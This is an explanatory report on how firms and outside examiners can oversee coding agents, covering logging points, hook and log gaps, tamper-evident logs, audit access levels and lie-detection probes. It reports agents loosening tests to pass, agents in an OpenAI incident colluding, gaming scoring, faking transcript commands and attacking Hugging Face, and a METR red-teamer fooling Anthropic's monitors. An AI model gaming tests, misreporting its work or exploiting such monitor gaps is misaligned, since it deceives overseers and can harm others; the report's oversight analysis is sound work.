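A reviewer from another vendor can also raise false alarms because it doesn't know the author's tools. Song's cross-model reviewers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. A keyword count attributed 187 of them to gaps or biases in the reviewer's training, and in 136 of those the reviewer claimed some feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist. A customer could easily mistake such errors for deliberate harshness toward a competitor. The payment firm could test whether Codex is harder on Claude's work than on its own by mixing some of Codex's changes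 with Claude's, removing the names, and having people check the faults Codex reports.

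## Where a shared oversight layer can watch coding agents, and what it misses

The payment firm's oversight layer has to collect evidence while A's agent works, because a pull request won't show that the agent altered live customer records while fixing the refunds code. The layer can collect this evidence at five points: the traffic between the harness and the model, the harness itself, the machine and network where commands run, the repository, and the system that builds and tests the code.

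### Model traffic

The firm can route the harness's requests to the model through a gateway, a server that copies each request and forwards it to the model's provider. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting for the address that receives these requests. The gateway's copies contain the programmer's prompt, the files the agent read, the commands the model generated and the text those commands returned.

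The model's replies also pass through the gateway, which can hold back any that contain a forbidden command. But the gateway records only the text a command returns, not its other effects. If a script changes 40 refund records and prints "done", the only result the gateway records is "done". It also has no record of sessions the firm hasn't routed through it.

Coder, which sells development environments to banks and government agencies, offers a gateway that logs agent and model activity. Its president, Josh Epstein, argues that controls must sit in a layer the agents can't touch (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*). Epstein sells such a layer, but his argument is sound for records, because a log on the machine where the agent works is weaker evidence than one on a server the agent can't write to.

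### Events inside the harness

Claude Code and Codex both let a customer attach hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed moments. The most useful moment for oversight is just before the agent uses a tool. Suppose the customer has a hook that checks for commands aimed at the live database. Before running a command, the harness sends the hook the tool's name and input and waits for a response. If the hook returns "deny", the harness cancels the command and shows the model the reason.

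This works only if the hook works, because by default Claude Code usually carries out the action anyway when a hook crashes or times out. Anthropic has added an option that blocks the action instead, which a firm should switch on for any hook that enforces a rule. Without it, a mistyped file path is enough to disable the rule, and the only sign may be an error notice in the session.

A May 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a very similar system for Codex. It describes the check before a tool runs as a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary, because some shell commands and all web searches produced no hook event. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes additions OpenAI made in August, so a firm should test which events its own version produces.

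A hook can also call an AI model to judge an action. Claude Code has a built-in hook type for this, but it sends the action to a Claude model, so the vendor's own model would be judging its agent. A neutral layer would use the simplest type of hook, which runs a program of the firm's choice. That was also the only type that worked in Codex in May.

The firm writes the checks, but the vendor decides which events can trigger them and what information each event provides. Within those limits, administrators can install hooks in both products that programmers can't switch off. GitHub offers the same for Copilot.

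Both harnesses can also export a log of events to a server of the firm's choice. This log can't block anything, but it covers some things that hooks don't, such as how long each model request took and how many tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure use) it consumed.

### The machine and the network

Every command an agent runs becomes a process on a computer, whichever vendor made the agent. The operating system and security software can record the process, the files it changes and the connections it opens. They can also block these actions. A sandbox restricts which folders a process can write to and whether it can use the network, and a network proxy can refuse connections to particular destinations.

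OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex on its own engineers' machines. A sandbox limits where Codex can write. A network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one. The payment firm could protect its database similarly by giving the machines where agents work no route to it. That would stop A's and B's agents equally well, without anyone having to interpret what either agent intended.

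Machine records show that a process started or a file changed, but not what the programmer had asked for. OpenAI's security team therefore reads them alongside the Codex logs, using an AI system that analyzes each alert for people to check. The machine's records may also show only that something connected to a database, so the firm needs the database's own log to find out which refunds changed.

If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the firm has no security software on that machine and depends on whatever data the vendor exports. The firm may also have to configure that export separately, because a configuration file on a programmer's laptop doesn't apply to the cloud session.

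### The repository and the build system

The repository records commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests, approvals and merges. The platform runs it, and the firm sets the rules, such as requiring a second person's approval before a merge. These rules can stop a bad change from entering the product, but the repository has no record of commands that left the files unchanged.

The build system runs the tests on the proposed code, usually on a fresh machine, so the firm can check the agent's closing message without relying on the agent. If the agent reports that the tests pass but they fail in the build system, the firm can block the merge.

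However, a test the agent has loosened passes in both places. The firm can catch many of these cases by running the new code against both the tests from before the session and the agent's version. If the code passes only the agent's version, a person should decide whether the agent was right to change the tests.

| Observation point | What it records | Who controls it | Can it block? | What is missing |
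| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model traffic | Prompts, replies, requested commands and the text they return | The firm, if it runs the gateway | Yes, by holding back a request or reply | Other effects of a command; encrypted reasoning |
| Harness hooks | Tool names, inputs and results | The firm writes the checks; the vendor defines the events | Yes, before the action, if the hook works | Actions that produce no event |
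| Harness log export | Requests, decisions, results, timing and token use | The firm chooses the destination; the vendor defines the content | No | Redacted or shortened text; full reasoning |
| Machine and network | Processes, file changes and connections | The firm on its own machines; the vendor in its cloud | Yes | The purpose of an action; changes inside a remote database |
| Repository | Commits, pull requests, approvals and merges | The platform, under rules the firm sets | Yes, at the merge | Actions that leave the files unchanged |
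| Build and test system | The version tested and the test results | Usually the firm | Yes, before merge or release | How the agent made the change; faults no test covers |

### One task in two vendors' logs

Suppose one programmer gives "fix the failing tests in the refunds module" to Claude Code and another gives it to Codex. The hooks and exported logs would produce events like these:

| Step | Claude Code | Codex | Common record |
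| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The programmer sends the request | `UserPromptSubmit`; `claude_code.user_prompt` | `UserPromptSubmit`; `codex.user_prompt` | Request received |
| The agent is about to run the tests | `PreToolUse`, tool `Bash` | `PreToolUse`, tool `Bash` | Command proposed |
| The agent reads the test file successfully with a shell command | `PostToolUse`; `claude_code.tool_result` | `PostToolUse`; `codex.tool_result` | Command finished |
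| The agent is about to edit the rounding function | `PreToolUse`, tool `Edit` | `PreToolUse`, tool `apply_patch` | Edit proposed |
| The agent finishes its turn | `Stop` | `Stop` | Turn ended |

The common record would hold one entry per event, with the time, the session, the agent and its version, the model, the shared event name, the file or command involved, and the result. It should also keep the vendor's original event so the firm can correct a faulty translation later. An independent project, *Codex CLI Adapter*, already translates Codex's hook events into a shared format and preserves the original tool name and the identifiers for each turn and tool use.

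The event names are so similar that a careless translation could easily treat one vendor unfairly. Claude Code has a separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`, for tools that fail, whereas Codex reports a command that ends in an error under the ordinary `PostToolUse`. A layer that read only `PostToolUse` could count Codex's failed commands and miss Claude Code's, making Codex look more error-prone even if both agents failed equally often.

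The layer also has to get the model's name from a different place for each agent. Codex includes it with every hook event, but Claude Code's hooks give it less reliably, so the layer should take it from Claude Code's exported log. Claude Code numbers the events in that log, but the numbering restarts with each new process, and a resumed session can repeat earlier numbers. Sorting by time first keeps the session's events in the right order.

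Vendors are making translation easier. Codex lets customers use Claude Code's names `Edit` and `Write` when they specify which tools a hook should cover, and Copilot accepts more than one spelling of its event names. But other agents differ more, and Agentic Software Engineering, a guide for developers, warns that a project would have to maintain separate hooks for each agent. Both vendors caution that the format of their saved session files can change, so the oversight layer should rely on hooks and exported events where it can.

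OpenTelemetry, one of two open standards that help, gives programs a common way to send logs and traces to a collector. Both Claude Code and Codex use it, so the firm can send both agents' logs to one server or rent a collector from a company such as Amazon. AWS accepts Codex's logs whichever company provides the model. But the agents' main event names still begin with `claude_code` or `codex`, and the firm has to decide which events are equivalent.

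The other standard, W3C Trace Context, gives related events a shared identifier. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes this identifier to the shell commands it runs. If the firm's database scripts pass it on, an investigator can trace a changed refund back to the step in the agent's session. Claude Code can also record the identifier of each commit the agent makes, which connects the session to the pull request and the build.

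### What the vendors leave out of the record

The firm can log much of the missing information by changing the default settings. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists separate settings for the text of requests, the model's answers and the details of tool use, all off by default. With only basic logging enabled, the record of A's agent altering the database would show that it ran a shell command, whether the command succeeded and how long it took, but not the command itself.

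Codex's log export is also off by default, and it removes the text of the programmer's request unless the firm chooses to include it. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, again in a copy from May 2026, says the record of a tool's result includes a snippet of the output. Claude Code shortens long tool inputs in its log to roughly 4,000 characters in total, so a hook, which gets the input directly from the harness, is a better source for a long command.

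The firm can't fill every gap by changing a setting. Anthropic excludes Claude's thinking from the log of its answers and removes earlier thinking from the copies of requests that Claude Code can export. OpenAI's list of log events mentions reasoning only as a setting, and its usage metrics count reasoning tokens. Codex's session files hold the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

The common record should therefore distinguish between information the vendor withheld and cases where there was nothing to record. Otherwise, a checker might pass an agent because its reasoning was unavailable. The record should also indicate when it is unknown who made a request. For example, when employees use Claude from a shared channel, it works under the organization's identity, so the user fields don't reliably identify who asked.

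### How a hash-linked log exposes changes

Once the layer has a common record, the firm needs some assurance that nobody will alter it after an incident. A hash-linked log provides this by making each entry's fingerprint depend on the one before:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ e_t)

Here e_t is entry number t, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The log starts from a fixed value h₀. Suppose A's session has three entries:

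| Entry | Content | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| e₁ | Ran the refund tests; two failed | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | Ran a command on the live database | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| e₃ | Edited the rounding function | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |

If someone later changes "live database" to "test database" in e₂, recomputing the log gives a different h₂. h₃ is calculated from h₂, so it changes too. An investigator who has the original h₃ can see that the log no longer matches it. Deleting e₂ would also cause a mismatch.

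The investigator needs a copy of h₃ from another source, because whoever controls the whole log could change e₂ and recompute every later fingerprint. The firm could send the latest fingerprint to the referee and both vendors every few minutes. It then couldn't quietly rewrite the log during a dispute, and the vendors would learn nothing useful about its code.

But the method can't show whether every event reached the log. If the harness never reported the database command, the log would contain only the test run and the edit, with fingerprints H(h₀ ‖ e₁) and H(H(h₀ ‖ e₁) ‖ e₃), and it would still be valid. The method also can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it.

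To find missing events, the firm has to compare records from different observation points. If the database counted 14 connections from the programmer's machine during the session and the session record contains 13, one connection is unexplained. The programmer may have made it themselves, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The comparison is most useful when different organizations or systems keep the two records, because one broken hook can't create the same gap in both.

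### GitHub Agent HQ as a shared platform

GitHub hosts Claude and Codex alongside Copilot on a platform called Agent HQ. A programmer can give one task to several agents and compare the results. The agents use the identity controls, branch permissions and audit logs that GitHub's customers already apply to people, according to VentureBeat.

GitHub previewed the administrators' part in October 2025 (*Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview*) and made most of it generally available the following February (*Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*, 2026). Administrators can choose which agents and models the organization may use. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), they can set this by team and by repository. They can also search for sessions by agent, including agents from other vendors, and protect the files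 that define the company's custom agents from unauthorized edits.

Each entry in the audit log shows whether an agent acted and on whose behalf. A separate event records when a session started, finished or failed. GitHub claims that this gives customers "full visibility into what your agents are up to", but the payment firm couldn't learn from these fields alone which commands an agent ran. To see the commands, an administrator has to open the individual session's details.

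GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* describes several limits. The list of sessions covers only the last 24 hours, so a firm that wants a longer history has to send the audit log to its own storage. Copilot's cloud agent and the agents from other vendors have separate policies, so switching one off doesn't switch off the others. The policies for other vendors' agents apply to their use on GitHub.com, and GitHub doesn't manage agents that run in the Visual Studio Code editor on a programmer's machine.

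This last limit matters a lot for the payment firm, whose programmers may do most of their work on their own machines. If one of them runs Claude Code in a terminal, GitHub receives the commits and pull request but not the session that produced them. GitHub also offers a settings file that restricts what Copilot can do on users' machines, but it doesn't cover other vendors' local agents, which follow their own settings.

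Controls on outside tools are split in a similar way. Agents often reach databases and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to tools. A firm can keep a private list of approved MCP connections, but GitHub applies that list only to Copilot's command-line tool and to code editors, not to agents that run in GitHub's cloud.

Agent HQ shows that vendors will let their agents work inside a competitor's platform and under its access rules. It works less well as a complete oversight layer because it covers the shared repository much better than the machines where many sessions run. GitHub's own interest in Copilot is a further weakness.

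### The cost of 500 reviews a day

Suppose the payment firm has an AI model review all 500 pull requests its agents produce each day. To estimate the cost, we can start with Xiang and colleagues, who published the cost per extra problem solved when Codex or Claude reviewed Codex's drafts. Multiplying each reviewer's figure by the number of extra problems solved with its reviews gives the cost of all 116 reviews.

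| Reviewer | Cost of 116 reviews | Cost per review | 500 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | $0.95 × 15 = $14.25 | $0.12 | about $61 a day |
| Claude | $1.40 × 21 = $29.40 | $0.25 | about $127 a day |

Those problems were single-file puzzles, so this estimate is probably too low for real pull requests. If a review of the refunds module cost 20 times as much because the model had to read more code, Claude's cost would rise to about $2,530 a day. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the firm could measure it by reviewing 50 of its own pull requests and checking the bill.

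Programmers' time could easily cost as much. If each review produced one comment that took a programmer three minutes to consider, 500 reviews a day would take 25 hours, or $2,000 at an assumed $80 an hour. A cheaper reviewer that raises more false alarms may therefore cost the firm more overall.

Besides pull requests, the layer has to examine session records. A record can contain hundreds of tool calls and may be much longer than the code change the session produced, so the firm might review only a sample. Suppose ten of the day's 500 sessions, or 2%, contain a serious violation. A random sample of 50 would include one of them on average, with about a 65% chance of including at least one. Daily samples of this size are enough to discover a recurring problem within a few days, but they would miss most individual incidents. The firm needs a simple automatic rule that checks every session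 for commands that could do immediate damage.

### Delay and privacy

Checking an action before it happens makes the agent wait. In a session with 200 tool calls, a simple rule that takes half a second per call adds 100 seconds. An AI model that takes five seconds to judge each call adds nearly 17 minutes, and programmers will want to switch it off. The firm could reserve the slow check for risky commands, such as those that touch a database or delete files.

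It could also run slow checks in the background. Vaughan describes this option for Codex, and Claude Code has it too. The agent doesn't wait for these checks, so they can report a bad command but can't prevent it. Codex gives an ordinary hook up to ten minutes by default, which is far too long for a check on routine commands.

Recording enough to investigate an incident also means recording sensitive material. A failed test may print a customer's name and card details, and the agent may read a file that contains a password. With full logging on, this text can end up in the oversight layer, where more people may be able to read it. Logging also affects programmers' privacy, because the log can connect every request to the employee who typed it.

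The payment firm can reduce these risks by running the layer on its own servers, removing passwords and customer data before storage, and deleting full session text after a fixed period. It could give an outside referee the event types, times and results for every session, and the full text only when there is something to investigate. The referee would also receive a fingerprint of each full entry in advance, so it could later confirm that the firm had handed over the original text. Each entry should include a random value that the firm keeps secret until it hands over the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short command, compute its fingerprint and check whether the guess was right.

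## How much access to models, records and staff an examiner needs

The payment firm's oversight layer can show that A's agent ran a command on the live database, but not whether this happens at other companies. Suppose the firm complains, vendor A replies that the fault is isolated, and the firm finds no second case in its next 3,000 sessions. The firm can then be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%. But if A's agent runs a million sessions a day for all its customers, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 incidents a day.

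### Claims that customers' logs can't settle

It is even harder to tell from outside whether training encouraged a fault. Vendors train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program awards points, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the program checks only whether the tests pass, an agent can earn full points by loosening a test. The payment firm may notice loosened tests in its pull requests, but it can't tell whether the agent learned to do this in training or misunderstood the task.

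The evidence an examiner needs therefore depends on the claim:

| What vendor A claims | Evidence that would test the claim | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent didn't touch the live database in this session | The session record and the database's own log | The payment firm |
| The fault is isolated | Other customers' session records and A's incident reports | A and its other customers |
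| Training didn't reward loosened tests | Training tasks, scoring rules and records of training runs | A |
| The new version has fixed the fault | Many runs of the old and new versions on the same tasks | A, unless it still sells the old version |
| The safety classifier blocks risky commands | Attempts to provoke such commands, with the classifier on and off | A has to permit them |
| The agent didn't knowingly lie in its closing message | Its full reasoning, and perhaps the model's internal activity | A |
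| Customers use the version that passed the tests | Release records and a way to identify the running version | A and the payment firm |

Even A may be unable to prove that a fault is isolated, because some customers don't let it keep their data.

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, proposed in July 2026 how outsiders should investigate serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with an AI classifier to count similar episodes.

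For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If a search found 400 training runs in which the agent loosened a test and received full points, A could still argue that the agent learned to loosen tests from something else. Retraining without those runs would test that argument, though it would be expensive for a large model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

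### Two scales for describing access

Two papers from January 2026 propose standard levels so that an examiner can state briefly what a company let it see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies the access itself. With black-box access, an examiner can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner inspect and change the model's internal state. Grey-box access falls in between.

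| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, including the full reasoning, versions trained without refusals, and the option to switch safety filters off | Standing instructions, available tools, broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and further training on the examiner's own data | Also tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
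| AL3 | White-box | Also a breakdown of the training data, the design of the harness, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often allowed much less. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can rarely build new tests or repeat failed ones.

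Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for finding dangerous abilities in models, and their order suits coding agents less well. An examiner of vendor A's agent would want the harness design from the start, but the levels include it only at the highest, AL3. Even AL3 doesn't include the scoring rules or records of individual training runs, so an examiner with full AL3 access might still be unable to tell whether training rewarded the agent for loosening tests. None of the levels includes interviews with staff.

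*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of confidence that a reader can have in an audit's conclusions. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper says neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

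An examiner with deep access could still reach a conclusion that deserves little confidence. If vendor A gave the examiner white-box access to its model's internal activity but chose which sessions the examiner saw, A could have removed evidence of problems from that sample. A useful report would therefore state what the examiner could see and which facts it had to take on trust.

### When more data can replace access

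Deep access could expose a vendor's trade secrets, so an examiner should know which requests are worth a long negotiation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of extra access with that of extra data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it contained, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

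One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, measured as the gap between its average predictions for each group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs are enough to calculate the gap.

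Some questions about coding agents are similar. Suppose A's agent loosens tests in 6% of tasks and B's agent in 3%. If an examiner runs n tasks with each, the standard error of the measured difference is

√[(0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97)/n]

With 200 tasks per agent, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which is larger than the real difference of 3 points. With 1,000 tasks, it falls to about 1.8 points. An examiner who wants to know which agent does this more often should ask for a larger testing budget before asking for access to either model's internals.

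Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect a dishonest developer, and found that data could not replace access in that test. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for a different input, chosen so that the answer would look plausible. Using 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers measured how often the probe scored a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

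A probe given only the classifiers' yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised this by 0.08 on average. The internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. This brought the average to only about 0.69, so even full access left many manipulations undetected.

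A vendor of coding agents could cheat in a related way by sending the examiner's requests to a better-behaved model than its customers use. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this, but an examiner who sees only outputs would have a similar problem, because they couldn't tell from a good answer which model produced it.

### Detecting lies from inside a model

Lie detection was the task closest to catching a false closing message from an agent. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The researchers trained probes on 100 to 3,000 labeled transcripts and measured how often a probe rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply.

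| What the probe could use | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

On average, a little internal access helped more than having 30 times as much data. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this task, an examiner could reasonably settle for one layer, which a vendor might grant more readily than full access. The results varied by model, however, and for Mistral's model the deeper layers kept helping and more transcripts could make up for having no internal access.

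The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One of the new tests used models that gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47 with 3,000 transcripts, no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts often slightly lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the kind of lie they were trained on.

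These limits are serious for anyone who wants to use such a probe on a coding agent. Lying about a simple fact when told to is very different from falsely claiming, after 200 tool calls, that a refund bug is fixed. The classifiers in the other two tasks were much simpler still, with only five input values each. The experiments included none of the closed models that run inside Claude Code or Codex. Goyal and colleagues say that their three tasks don't represent all audits, and that a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

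An examiner of coding agents would also need labeled examples. The payment firm could supply some by comparing closing messages with the edited files and marking those that didn't mention a changed test. The probe might then detect that omission, but the examiner should test it on other false claims before relying on it.

Charnock and colleagues are more skeptical about substituting one resource for another. They point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find from outputs even if the examiner has all the training data. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, since it lets an examiner get precise results from fewer runs. Together with the experiments, this suggests deciding how much access an examiner needs separately for each claim. Outputs may be enough to compare how often two agents break a rule, but not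 to rule out a backdoor.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of a July 2026 hacking incident shows how much outsiders could learn from extensive records with little access to the main model. OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which could not be solved as intended. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. They looked for ways to fool the scoring system, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

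These were OpenAI's internal tests, so the investigation doesn't show how Codex behaves in customers' code. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own 37-page account, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

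METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
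5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the exercises themselves contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern, although METR had recommended investigating both. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and plans for repairs.

One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents on the message board. The investigators could report this remark but had no mandate to check it. The interview was valuable because a customer reading transcripts would probably never have learned of this possible cause, but confirming it would have required examining the training.

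The investigators also had to wait for a full set of transcripts. They had planned a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. For that visit and a second in early August, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack worked but not reliably how common it was, because it leaves out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main board. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

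The investigators checked how complete their collection was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the investigators thought they had a little over 90% of these agents' activity on the board. A referee could check a coding-agent vendor's records the same way, by picking database changes or commits at random and asking for the session behind each one.

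Some of the records were also false. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained at least one such false command. All the cases it found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out ones that were harder to spot. Outside examiners therefore need records from systems the agent can't alter, even when a company gives them everything it has.

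The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain roughly a billion words, and one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

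This help created a problem because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. It often accepted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't clearly describe this as deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. A referee could reduce this risk by having models from two vendors analyze the same records, if the examined company allowed its data to leave its systems.

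The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented an obvious test of the investigators' conclusion that impossible exercises had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. With access to the model, they could have given it solvable and impossible exercises under the same conditions and compared how often it cheated.

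OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. METR states that the deletions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

These terms don't fit any one level of Charnock and colleagues' scale. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts of an internal test, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and transcripts of that kind appear only at AL3. But they had less than AL1 access to the main model and far less than 20 days. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to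 the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

Both judgments are reasonable. The investigation gave the public a detailed account of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and that account was more credible than one OpenAI could have produced alone. But it did not examine the causes in training, which matter most for deciding whether a repair will work.

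### One examination of four companies

METR had arranged broader access earlier in the year, before there was an incident to investigate. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used those models.

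METR negotiated this access as a joint pilot project with a separate review for each company. Its lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), say METR examined each participant's models, reviewed confidential information about their abilities and controls, and prepared a private report for each. It could then publish general conclusions without disclosing everything it had seen. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it free access to their models.

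The closest access was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent several weeks with access to internal systems. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* identifies him as David Rein. He played a misbehaving AI agent trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, and he disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR notes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes, much as they can read an AI agent's written reasoning.

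An examiner could hardly have learned this by prompting Claude, since the weakness was in the surrounding systems. But in its account, METR mentions such a placement only at Anthropic. If an examiner finds five weaknesses at a company that lets it inside and one at a company that only answers questions, the more open company will look worse in a published comparison. To treat vendors fairly, a referee should inspect each one the same way or publish the differences in access beside the results.

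METR also relied partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. This matters because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning is less useful if training has taught the agent to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. To verify these statements, METR would have needed access to the training process.

Examining several companies helped show whether misbehaviour was isolated. METR used public reports, private reports from the companies and its own tests to document 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Any one company could have described its own cases as unusual. These incidents can't establish the rate of misbehaviour, though, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported. The report also covered agents working inside AI companies, where permissions and safeguards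 may be quite different from those at the payment firm.

### When the tested version changes

If a referee spends 20 business days testing A's agent and A releases a new version on day 15, the test results may be accurate but describe a product that customers no longer use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the weeks before its release. Even if the model stays the same, a new harness can change how the agent behaves. The Claude model that nearly always appointed itself as judge inside Claude Code rarely did so when researchers ran it without that harness.

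METR dealt with the problem by limiting its claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a risk report Anthropic issued in February, states that its conclusions apply to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not to Claude Mythos Preview. This is honest, but the review gives no assurance to customers who use a later model.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one changes. For A's agent, the list would include the model, the harness, its standing instructions, the permission mode and the safety filters. The payment firm would also have to check its own settings and connected tools, because a finding about an agent without database access is little evidence of how an agent with that access would behave.

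The referee would never finish if every small update invalidated its finding. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining occasional thorough reviews with extra reviews after major changes and continuous automatic checks. The referee could run a set of 200 tasks after each harness update and save the longer examination for a new model or a serious incident. Repeating the same tasks would catch the return of a known fault but might miss a new one, so the referee should change some of them each time.

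Gambling regulators have a stricter way to make sure the machine in use is the one that passed. Under GLI-11, a standard for gaming machines published by the testing company Gaming Laboratories International, manufacturers submit their source code, and the laboratory checks that it produces the same program they want approved. The standard also requires that the installed program can be checked with outside equipment, so an inspector in the casino can compute the program's fingerprint and compare it with the approved one.

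The payment firm could do the same with the part of the harness that runs on its own machines. The referee would publish the fingerprint of the version it tested, and the firm would block any other version until the referee had checked it. This might delay security updates, so the firm would need an exception for urgent ones.

The model is harder to check because it runs on the vendor's servers. The payment firm can record the model name that A reports, but A could change the model or its safety filters without changing the name. An evaluator working inside A could compare the fingerprint of the running model with that of the tested one, and repeat the comparison without warning. The evaluator would also have to confirm that customers' requests go to that model.

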